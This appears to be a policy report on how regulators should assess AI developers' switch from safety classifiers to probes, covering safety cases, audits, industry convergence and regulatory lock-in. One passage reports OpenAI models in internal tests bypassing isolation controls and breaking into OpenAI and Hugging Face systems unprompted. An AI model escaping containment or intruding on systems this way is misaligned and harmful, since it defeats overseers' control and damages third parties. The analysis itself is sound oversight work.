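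Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case could become "paper safety", a document written only to justify a decision already made. They also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. A regulator could partly answer both criticisms by asking for dated records of why the developer chose probes, what else it considered and which tests went badly. A developer that wrote its safety case the week before release would struggle to produce these records.

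Precise numbers can disguise a weak argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an "illusion of rigor". A safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a target of 1 in 10,000, but according to the case's own list of open problems, nobody has derived the figure or assessed how confident to be in it. The list also includes the problem that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond.

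Such a list shows reviewers where the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each objection and the assumptions behind them. For example, a developer might plan to update its model only once a year and, for that reason, dismiss the possibility that updates would weaken its probes. If it later switched to monthly updates, reviewers would know to reopen the question.

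There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners in other industries think they do. Safety cases shouldn't replace the paired test. They are useful here mainly because the developer has to explain how a result from a few thousand attempts bears on a risk that nobody can measure directly.

### Evidence that the public can't see

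Publishing every successful jailbreak would help attackers, including those targeting the three developers that still use classifiers. Maple and colleagues therefore let only authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the exact prompts, templates and code from their benchmark.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar approach for safety papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their evidence by default. If that would be dangerous, they would show it to confidential reviewers and publish a summary. If even confidential review was impossible, they could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

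Regulators could adopt the same rule. The FTC could at least assess Riyo's error rates, because the agency saw them even though the public did not. A developer that refused to show its red-team results even to the regulator could not expect a finding that its probes were equivalent to the accepted method.

Someone independent must also be able to check that the confidential results are genuine. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors depend less on information from the company as the levels rise, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. For the leading developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend aiming soon for the second level, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on the company's statements.

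OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes a secure on-site environment and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with such access could run both the classifier and the probes themselves without taking dangerous prompts out of the building.

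The regulator could then publish the margin, the number of attempts, the overall result and the conditions under which its finding would lapse. It should be more careful about publishing failure rates for each type of harm, because those would show attackers where the probes are weakest.

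## What does it prove when most developers adopt the same alternative?

When most developers adopt the same alternative, how much their choice proves depends on why they made it and whether each decided independently. If four of the seven frontier developers have replaced their classifiers with probes, a regulator might conclude that the experts have settled the matter, especially since counting developers is much easier than testing the two safeguards against each other. That testing takes thousands of attempts and access to each developer's systems.

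### Why developers might converge

| Why the four switched | What a regulator would expect to find | What the switches reveal about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Probes are safer | Each developer's own tests favoured probes before it switched | A lot, if the tests were sound |
| Probes are equally safe and cheaper | Tests show similar failure rates, and computing bills fall | Probes are probably adequate |
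| Probes lose less business | The switch follows complaints from blocked customers, and few tests measure attacks | Very little |
| Developers copied a leader or bought from one supplier | The switches follow one company's announcement; the probes share settings and failures | As much as one developer's judgement |
| Competition pushed everyone to relax | The switches follow rivals' launches, and other safeguards weaken too | Safety may have fallen |

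Several of these can be true at once. Probes might both stop more attacks and cost less, which makes it hard to tell what motivated the four switches. If probes had been slower and more expensive than classifiers, the regulator could have ruled out cost as the motive.

The order in which each company converted its models is also a clue to why it switched. A developer that thought probes were safer would probably use them first on its most dangerous model, whereas one that wanted to save money would start with its most heavily used. Dated records of tests from before the switch would help too.

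### What a four-to-three split is worth

Suppose that, before anyone chooses, probes and classifiers are equally likely to be the safer method. Each of the seven developers judges independently and is right 70% of the time. The chance that at least four of them are right is the sum of the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven are:

0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 ≈ 0.87

A majority is right about 87% of the time, more often than any single developer. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why groups can judge better than their members.

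But 87% is an average over every possible split, including unanimous ones. Once the regulator knows that the split is four to three, it should use that split. If probes are safer, four developers were right and three were wrong. If classifiers are safer, it is the other way round. The ratio of the two probabilities is:

(0.7⁴ × 0.3³) ÷ (0.3⁴ × 0.7³) = 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 7/3

Three choices on each side cancel out, leaving one. The regulator should therefore be 70% confident in probes, exactly as if it had asked a single developer. Larger majorities are worth far more:

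| Split in favour of probes | Odds that probes are safer multiply by | Resulting probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 5 to 2 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 6 to 1 | 69 | 98.6% |
| 7 to 0 | 377 | 99.7% |

These figures assume that the developers decided independently. If all seven copied one leader, a unanimous choice would multiply the odds by only 7/3. Copying can also reverse the result. Suppose three of the four switchers copied the first, while the three companies that kept classifiers decided independently. Only one independent judgement would then favour probes, against three for classifiers, and the probability that probes are safer would fall to about 16%. If the developers chose purely on cost, and would have switched whether or not probes were safer, their choices would not change the odds.

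The split can also be stronger evidence for probes than it looks, because a company may have kept the classifier without judging it safer. It may never have examined probes, or its lawyers may have wanted the protection of the safe harbour. Suppose each developer had a 40% chance of switching if probes were safer and a 10% chance if they weren't. Each switch would then multiply the odds that probes are safer by 4, and each decision to stay would multiply them by two-thirds. Four switches and three stays would multiply the odds by about 76.

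These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the same four-to-three split gave answers from 16% to almost 99%, depending on how the companies decided, so a regulator that knows only the count can't tell which answer applies.

### What common practice proves in law

American courts faced a similar problem with radios. In March 1928, a gale off the American east coast sank two coal barges under tow. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tug owners could point out that only one tug line routinely supplied its boats with radios.

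In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radio receivers, even though most tug owners didn't supply them either. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he held that courts must decide for themselves what care requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

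Under that reasoning, the four developers couldn't defend their probes merely by pointing out that they were in the majority, and the other three couldn't defend their classifiers by pointing out that everyone once used them. The one tug line with radios was right when nearly all its competitors did without them, so a regulator should also look at what the most careful developer does, even if no other developer has followed it.

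The glossary of the EU's code of practice (Samwald et al.) makes a similar distinction. It defines "best practice" as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of the riskiest models as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

*AI Act Documents* says the safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so four companies could be most of the group whose acceptance counts. But the definition of best practice requires them to accept probes as the method that best deals with the risk. Probes would be common practice but fail that definition if the companies use them because they are cheap and would admit that classifiers stop more attacks.

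Even real best practice may not satisfy the code. According to one of its recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also commit to having a state-of-the-art safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) interprets this as a duty to "meet and exceed" best practices. Under that interpretation, a developer can't prove it has met the duty just by showing that it follows common practice.

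### The case for trusting the majority

Developers know far more than regulators about how their safeguards work. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) is highly critical of self-regulation, yet it argues that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier systems comes from building them. It also argues that each year of progress widens the gap between what the companies can assess and what outsiders can.

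Developers also see many failures first. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI could use its logs to work out which controls had failed. A regulator relying on a list of accepted methods might have kept recommending one of those controls for months.

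Four companies that independently give up the protection of a safe harbour presumably have a reason. A regulator with no evidence of its own would do better to follow them than to guess.

Developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to take their evidence seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their choice without evidence. If each company knows that probes work better, it should have results it can show regulators confidentially. Developers also know more than regulators about computing costs and lost customers, so regulators can't infer from that knowledge whether developers chose probes because they work better or because they save money or keep customers.

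### How developers have moved in practice

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of convergence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks covered safeguards for deployed models, and eleven covered protecting model weights.

Those twelve companies did not arrive at the idea independently. METR had introduced it earlier in 2023, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges drawing on METR's proposal. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also promised to publish such policies. The frameworks may still be a good idea, but their adoption by twelve companies is much weaker evidence of that than twelve independent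 decisions would be.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers. In a blog post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) says the original policy pushed it to develop them and that some other companies have built similar ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' safeguards and likewise found real-time monitoring classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5 and narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons on xAI's Grok 4.

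Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the leader, and the order of events doesn't prove that other companies copied it. OpenAI deployed GPT-5 under its own "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. Several companies' models became dangerous enough to need such safeguards at about the same time, so the companies could have arrived at similar safeguards independently. Saving money is a poor explanation for the shared choice, because a classifier uses computing power and blocks some legitimate customers.

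Widespread adoption of classifiers is some evidence that developers think they are better than nothing. It doesn't show that classifiers are better than probes, or that all of them are effective. Timm and colleagues broke Grok 4.5 cheaply but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so companies can use methods with the same name that differ enormously in strength.

**Refusal training.** The same comparison lists "safe-completion" training among GPT-5's safeguards. This teaches a model to help as much as it safely can in cases where older training taught it to refuse outright. A safe completion could reduce risk by giving a vague answer to a borderline question that the model might otherwise have answered in full. It could also please customers who dislike refusals. The comparison doesn't report the same change at other companies, so a regulator would have only one developer's choice to examine.

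**Vetted access.** Since October 2024, Anthropic has allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, relying on access controls and monitoring instead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still allows trusted users to be exempt from its classifiers. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their newest models to approved customers within hours of each other. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic then announced that the government would let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

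Both companies used vetting for the two releases in response to that month's federal restrictions, and OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". Developers can therefore also converge on a method because of a shared outside cause, even if they don't prefer it. In this case, the convergence is evidence of what officials wanted, but very weak evidence of which safeguard works best.

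The Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI then began rewriting its safety framework and adopted new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By November, it was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools.

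Only one company made this change, but it is better evidence about safety than the two vetted releases because it followed a known failure, OpenAI explained which control had been inadequate, and the replacement cost more. Embarrassment may also have motivated the change, and none of this shows how well the monitoring works. Still, a regulator could reasonably conclude that isolation alone should no longer count as enough for the most capable models.

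### When developers relax together

Developers have also loosened their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

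These reasons include both lessons learned and competitive pressure. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised more detailed public reports on risk. An earlier version of the policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. If several did, a regulator might see a new consensus against pause commitments when the shift had started with one company's decision.

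The new policy also makes Anthropic's future choices depend on its rivals'. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better, and could match it at comparable cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment, which could spread good methods quickly, though not necessarily safeguards that are much safer but also much more expensive. If Anthropic adopted a rival's method, the regulator couldn't treat that as a fully independent judgement of the method, but it could ask to see Anthropic's evidence.

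Developers have also moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic made its requirements less prescriptive in October 2024 and now calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 provides for a review of a safety case before deployment. OpenAI called for structured safety documents a year later. Developers could be learning from experience, since lists do go out of date, but they could equally be relaxing their standards, since an argument is easier to bend than a list.

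*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured the direction of such changes by tracing each commitment across twelve pairs of successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

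The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, just under half of the changes were weakenings. Zhu also relied heavily on language models to classify the changes, and no other person coded them independently. And a change in a document may not reflect a change in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company could strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes.

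Developers' explanations don't give a regulator enough information to judge their changes. Zhu looked for each change in the revision's changelog or announcement, where there was one. These failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions he traced. The EU code requires a changelog describing how and why a framework has changed, but a general statement such as "we made our requirements more flexible" could satisfy that. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it weakens or strengthens the framework. With such lists, a regulator could at least see whether the companies that adopted probes had weakened other safeguards at the same time.

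### Has deviance become normal?

Barkett and colleagues offer a theory of how an industry could relax its safety standards without anyone deciding to be reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of "normalization of deviance" by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the last launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that flying was unsafe.

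The paper identifies four mechanisms in *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that all four operate in AI companies:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work seem like an obstacle.
- **False assurance** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up work.
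- **Weakened oversight** leaves companies to check themselves, as Boeing employees did when they carried out much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

The theory describes a plausible danger for the seven developers. The first company switches to probes and nothing terrible happens. The second treats that as evidence for switching, and the third treats the first two switches as evidence. By the fourth switch, probes are normal practice, although nobody has properly tested them against classifiers. This could happen even if every company completed its own safety process.

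But the three case studies can't show how likely this is. Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters, so they have no comparison group of organisations that relaxed a rule, learnt from experience and had no accident. They acknowledge that their evidence from AI companies also fits honest learning, and that "consistency is not proof". Zhu's results only partly support the theory. Structural secrecy could explain why changelogs omit many changes, but Zhu argues that it can't explain why they omit weakenings more often. He thinks that pattern better fits organisations presenting a favourable picture to outsiders, though he doesn't infer intent. The two papers also aren't wholly independent, since Zhu thanks Barkett for early discussion of the project.

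Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from drift by looking at what prompts developers' revisions. Revisions that follow new safety information, such as an incident or a test result, suggest learning, while those that follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, suggest drift. OpenAI's new monitoring looks like learning by this standard. Anthropic's February revision is harder to classify, because the company cited both the limits of its tests and the behaviour of competitors.

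Public dates will rarely show whether a developer switched because of safety evidence or competition. Frontier companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch, and Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A regulator can learn more than outside researchers by asking each of the four developers for the documents in which it first proposed the switch to probes. If a developer cited a new jailbreak that beat the classifier, it was probably responding to safety information. If the reason was a competitor's faster product, the regulator has learnt why the developer switched but still needs to find out whether probes are safe.

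## How does a safe harbour lock in current practice, and what prevents it?

A developer that finds probes work better than its classifier may still keep the classifier, because leaving the safe harbour means gathering evidence that companies using the accepted method don't need and that the regulator may reject. When the European Commission published its code of practice, it promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*), which also means a heavier burden for everyone else. An optional method becomes compulsory in practice when the extra burden exceeds what a developer could gain by leaving.

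### When is it worth switching?

A developer that cares only about its own costs and benefits will switch from A to B if:

gain from B > added cost of proof + (chance of rejection × cost of rejection)

Suppose switching from a classifier to probes would be worth $10 million to a developer over two years, mostly through lower computing bills and fewer blocked customers. Proving that the probes are as good as the classifier would cost $4 million. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator would reject them soon after the switch. Rejection would cost $30 million, made up of the lost $10 million gain and $20 million from restoring the classifier and delaying a release. The expected cost of switching is therefore 4 + 0.3 × 30 = $13 million, which exceeds the $10 million gain, so the developer keeps the classifier.

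| Change (amounts in $ million) | Cost of proof | Chance of rejection | Cost of rejection | Gain needed | Expected gain | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 30% | 30 | 13 | 10 | No |
| Proof costs half as much | 2 | 30% | 30 | 11 | 10 | No |
| Rejection is half as likely | 4 | 15% | 30 | 8.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Rejection costs half as much | 4 | 30% | 15 | 8.5 | 10 | Yes |
| The regulator decides before the switch | 4 | 30% | 10 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
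| Probes bring half as much again | 4 | 30% | 35 | 14.5 | 15 | Just |

Even if the regulator paid for all the testing, the developer would still need a gain of $9 million to justify departing from accepted practice. The risk of rejection matters more here than the cost of testing, so an early decision from the regulator helps most.

The order can reverse if the regulator is known to like probes but demands thousands of red-team attempts. Proof might then cost $9.5 million and the chance of rejection might be only 5%, so the developer would need $11 million. Halving the cost of proof would be enough to make it switch, but halving the chance of rejection would not. Before choosing a reform, a regulator should find out whether the cost of proof or the risk of rejection is stopping developers.

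The gain in this model includes only what the developer receives, but most of the benefit of a safer method goes to the people it protects. If probes stopped twice as many attacks but saved little money, they might be worth only $2 million to the developer, and none of the changes in the table would make it switch. A cheaper method that was no safer could easily be worth switching to. High costs of leaving therefore most discourage the improvements that the public most needs.

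### Why the listed method pulls further ahead

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how an early lead can become permanent. In his 1989 model, which Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*, each new user makes a technique more valuable to the next. In one version, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But each newcomer compares A as it is now with an untried B and chooses A, so B never gets the users it needs. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) notes that the result can be inefficient even if every individual choice is rational.

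A safe harbour gives A its early lead, and each developer that uses A gives the regulator more experience of judging it. The first developer to try B needs a gain of $13 million to justify the attempt. If that developer's approval halved both the cost of proof and the chance of rejection for the next company, that company would need only $6.5 million. All seven developers could benefit if one of them tried B, but each would prefer to wait for another to do it.

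Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, critics of this theory, argue that people who can foresee a better outcome will find ways to reach it. For example, the supplier of B could sell it below cost at first, or seven frontier developers could share the cost of the first tests. Puffert replies that lock-in typically happens when nobody can foresee which technique will be better. This is usually the case with new safeguards.

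The critics are more convincing when they argue that lock-in may do little harm. The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies suggesting that its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, is at most 2–6% more efficient. Similarly, a regulator need not worry much if developers stay with a classifier that is slightly worse than probes, unless attackers have learnt to defeat it.

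Training can reinforce an early lead. According to the economist Paul David, typing schools first taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought those machines because they could hire people to use them, which gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY. Safety auditors who learned to audit text classifiers may likewise take longer to audit probes and charge more for it. Developers would then prefer classifiers, and auditors would get little practice with anything else.

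Past investment also favours A, because a company that has already paid for a classifier compares only the cost of running it with the full cost of probes. Puffert notes that this effect lasts only as long as the equipment does. It is probably weak for frontier AI because developers retrain their safeguards often, though they keep their staff and tools for longer.

Fear of liability may matter more. A developer whose listed classifier fails can point out that it used the method the regulator recommended. If the developer has switched to probes and they fail, a court will ask why it abandoned that method, even if the classifier would have missed the same attack. The manager who approved the switch may be blamed personally, while nobody is likely to lose their job for keeping the classifier.

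Companies that help write the list can also favour their own methods. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the EU code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Industry made up only about a fifth of the participants, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, but share of participants is a poor measure of influence. However, the companies' published complaints were mostly about excessive detail, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to write their own techniques into the rules.

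### What happened to power-plant scrubbers

Coal-fired power plants offer some evidence of how prescriptive rules affect innovation. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. They usually had to remove 90% of it. In 1990 Congress dropped this requirement and created a market in emission permits. Plants could now burn low-sulphur coal instead, and a plant with a very good scrubber could sell the permits it didn't need.

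*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001, a working paper; journal version 2003) compared innovation before and after the change. Popp combined data on 180 scrubbers with American patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997. He used the patents to estimate the knowledge available each year, giving old patents less weight and allowing time for new knowledge to spread. He then estimated how this knowledge affected the scrubbers' performance and running costs, accounting for coal prices and the regulations each plant faced.

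The number of patents did not rise after 1990, but the new ones made scrubbers both cheaper to run and better at removing pollution. Earlier patents had lowered running costs without noticeably improving removal. Four years after they were granted, a typical year's patents from the 1990s raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points or less for an earlier year's patents. Of the scrubbers under the 90% rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Of the 26 that started up under the 1990 law, 73% removed at least 95%.

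Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) judged the old rules much more favourably in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*. They found that the best scrubbers removed 95% of sulphur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the improvement in performance and capital cost came before the 1990 law. Inventors filed hardly any relevant patents before national regulation began in 1970, and at least 76 a year afterwards.

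The two findings can be reconciled because Taylor and colleagues' 95% figure describes the best equipment of the time, while Popp studied what plants installed. Engineers could build better scrubbers than the law required, but most plants had no reason to buy them.

Other studies give less support to the idea that flexibility encourages innovation. Lange and Bellas (2005), in *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation*, found that scrubbers became cheaper after 1990, but apparently in a single drop rather than a continuing decline. Taylor's later research on permit markets found that patenting peaked before trading began and then fell. Berkeley Lab attributes this partly to lower-than-expected permit prices, which reduced the likely return on new technology. Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012) concluded that governments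 should resist pressure to set emission caps too high. By contrast, Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, found that the European carbon market increased low-carbon patenting and research spending among the British firms it regulated.

The 1990 law also let plants choose their method and rewarded them for removing more pollution than they had to, so Popp's results can't show how much the freedom to choose would have achieved alone. A safe harbour already lets developers choose, but it usually gives them nothing for exceeding the objective. If a regulator only makes switching easier, it should expect cheaper safeguards, but not necessarily stronger ones. To get stronger ones, it would also have to tighten the objective or reward developers that exceed it, perhaps with faster reviews.

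### Detail and vagueness in the EU code's drafts

The companies that lobbied over the EU code argued that it would lock in current practice. The second draft, from December 2024, was twice as long as the first. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* describes many of its commitments for the riskiest models as "overly prescriptive, locking in rapidly evolving safety and security practices". Microsoft sent this paper to Germany's economy ministry in February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister, the country's public lobbying register.

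Its best example was a commitment to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment. A developer that automated its red-teaming might find more flaws in fewer hours, but would look worse under such a rule. Microsoft also wanted the measures for protecting stored weights to focus on outcomes. Another industry paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, asked for performance indicators tied to safety and transparency "without prescribing how to achieve that". Project DISCO, a blog of the technology lobby group CCIA, objected to detailed rules for setting up evaluation teams.

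Civil society groups worried that developers would use flexibility to do too little. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, wanted a standardised framework for assessing risk "that is not left to the discretion of individual providers". It later criticised the third draft for moving away from third-party evaluation as the default.

The companies were right that engineering hours measure effort, not safety. But Microsoft also opposed reassessing safety frameworks every six months, a requirement that doesn't tie anyone to a technique. Frequent review may be a burden, but it makes lock-in less likely. Requiring an outside evaluation also doesn't dictate which safeguard the evaluator must find. A regulator should accept the lock-in argument only when a company can name a better method that the rule would prevent or penalise.

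The final code gave developers more freedom over methods, and the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft, praised its "additional flexibility" (Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)). Yet the German industry association Bitkom (2025) complained that the code's testing duties were too vague. Companies want freedom to choose a method and certainty that the regulator will accept it, but no text can fully provide both.

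Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, argues in *The EU Code of Practice* that the code handles this fairly well by placing specific measures under broader goals. Campos thinks this makes the rules harder to game, because a company can't satisfy a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. This works only if the AI Office checks whether companies meet the goals as well as the measures.

### Remedies and their costs

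Stating the objective beside each method tells a developer what a replacement must achieve, which makes rejection of the replacement less likely. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread in other industries after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s led people to question rules that merely prescribed a product's design. The objective is hard to set, however. Developers may aim for exactly the number they are given, as the power plants did, but an objective that is only to "reduce" a risk provides little certainty.

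A regulator could list several methods in the safe harbour. If it listed both classifiers and probes, developers could move between them without a new argument, and auditors would have to learn both. A single flaw would also be less likely to expose every company. But the regulator would have to test and maintain each entry, and developers may all pick the cheapest, so the list would protect the public only as well as its weakest method. A developer with a third method would still need a new argument to use it.

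**Regulators could accept a method provisionally.** A trial of probes could start with the probes and the classifier both running and either able to block an answer, so that nothing the classifier would have stopped could get through. The developer would record each case in which only one of them blocked the answer, and human reviewers would check which was right. If the probes performed well, the developer could rely on them alone to block answers from a less capable model, while the classifier still recorded what it would have blocked.

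If the probes failed, rejecting them would be much less disruptive because the classifier would still be in place. In the meantime, the developer would pay for two safeguards and block more innocent users. Red-teaming would have to continue because the records would not show attacks that both safeguards missed. The greatest danger is that a temporary permission becomes permanent because the developer has come to depend on it. The permission should therefore end on a fixed date unless the developer has met conditions the regulator set at the start.

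**Deciding in advance.** Before the developer removes the classifier or plans a release around probes, the regulator rules on whether it will accept them. This is the most effective change in the table, but only if the ruling comes quickly. If probes will be useful for two years, a six-month wait reduces the expected gain to $7.5 million and the gain needed to about $6.3 million, so applying is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the wait reaches a little over ten months. The companies that asked the FTC to approve face estimation waited about that long, and the FTC refused without deciding whether the method was acceptable.

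A deadline for deciding applications would help, but a regulator with too few staff might meet it by refusing difficult applications or approving them carelessly. Officials who have approved a method may also be slow to admit later that it doesn't work. The ruling should cover only the facts the developer disclosed, and lapse if attackers defeat the method.

**Regulators could give listings an expiry date.** If A's listing expires and its users must prove it again for the same $4 million, proving B no longer adds any cost. The gain needed to justify switching falls to $9 million, so the developer switches. Expiry also exposes old methods to the scrutiny that new ones get. But it takes up everyone's time, including that of companies whose safeguards still work, and a good method could lose its protection because the regulator was busy. A short extension would prevent that, but the regulator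 should not be able to keep renewing it without looking at new evidence.

**Regulators could publish the alternatives they approve.** Every later applicant would then spend less on proving its method is safe and face a lower risk of rejection. The first applicant would not benefit, and its competitors could use the evidence it paid for, so publication could even make companies more inclined to wait for others to apply first. The regulator could compensate by paying for some of the first developer's tests.

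No single remedy deals with every cause. An advance ruling followed by a provisional trial would probably do the most to help the first developer to try probes. Publication may be enough for the fourth developer, which can point to three working examples.

### A list that changes too easily

Instability can keep developers on an old method, just as rigidity can. If a regulator overcorrected and accepted almost any new method, developers would have little reason to invest in a safeguard, because the list might soon change again. In the example, if probes stayed acceptable for only one year instead of two, the expected gain would fall to $5 million. The developer would need $5.5 million even with an immediate advance ruling, so it would not switch.

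Sudden changes can also hurt companies that innovated in good faith. During the 1980s, engineers developed cheaper "dry" scrubbers because repeated bills in Congress led them to expect demand. The 1990 law made it more economical to combine low-sulphur coal with a few conventional scrubbers, and the expected market disappeared. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research which found that too much regulatory uncertainty may stop innovation, while too little encourages companies to do only the minimum.

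Making the list of accepted safeguards easy to change also tends to weaken it. A developer will apply to replace a safeguard when the change saves it money, but has little reason to ask for a stricter list. Campos describes how Anthropic changed its security standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered insider threats. The company said it had revised its view of the risk, but Campos suspects it was also not ready to meet the original standard. Anthropic was changing its own policy, but a regulator that accepted late changes to its list would face the same pressure before every major release.

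The regulator can resist this by making methods easier to change than objectives. It can let developers replace a classifier with probes as soon as the evidence is good enough, but require a separate public decision, with reasons, before anyone loosens the limit on successful attacks. A developer that can't meet the limit before a launch would then have to delay the launch or restrict access to the model, rather than just propose a different safeguard.

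## What happened when regulators changed their rules to follow industry?

A regulator that adds probes to its list of accepted safety methods may not learn for years whether it was right, but regulators in other fields made comparable changes long enough ago that the results are known. American aviation officials let twin-engine airliners fly far out over the oceans, New Zealand let builders depart from prescribed methods, and bank supervisors let large banks measure their own risks. In all three cases, companies stood to save money and knew more about the new method than the regulator did.

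### Twin-engine airliners over the oceans

In 1953 American regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the aircraft's speed with one engine stopped. DeSantis (2013) explains in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* that the limit suited piston engines, which failed about once every 4,000 flight hours. Jet engines were much more reliable, and in the 1960s the FAA exempted three-engine jets from the rule. The rule still applied to twin-engine jets, but in 1977 the FAA began letting some of them fly up to 75 minutes from an airport on Caribbean routes, where airports were plentiful and the weather was stable.

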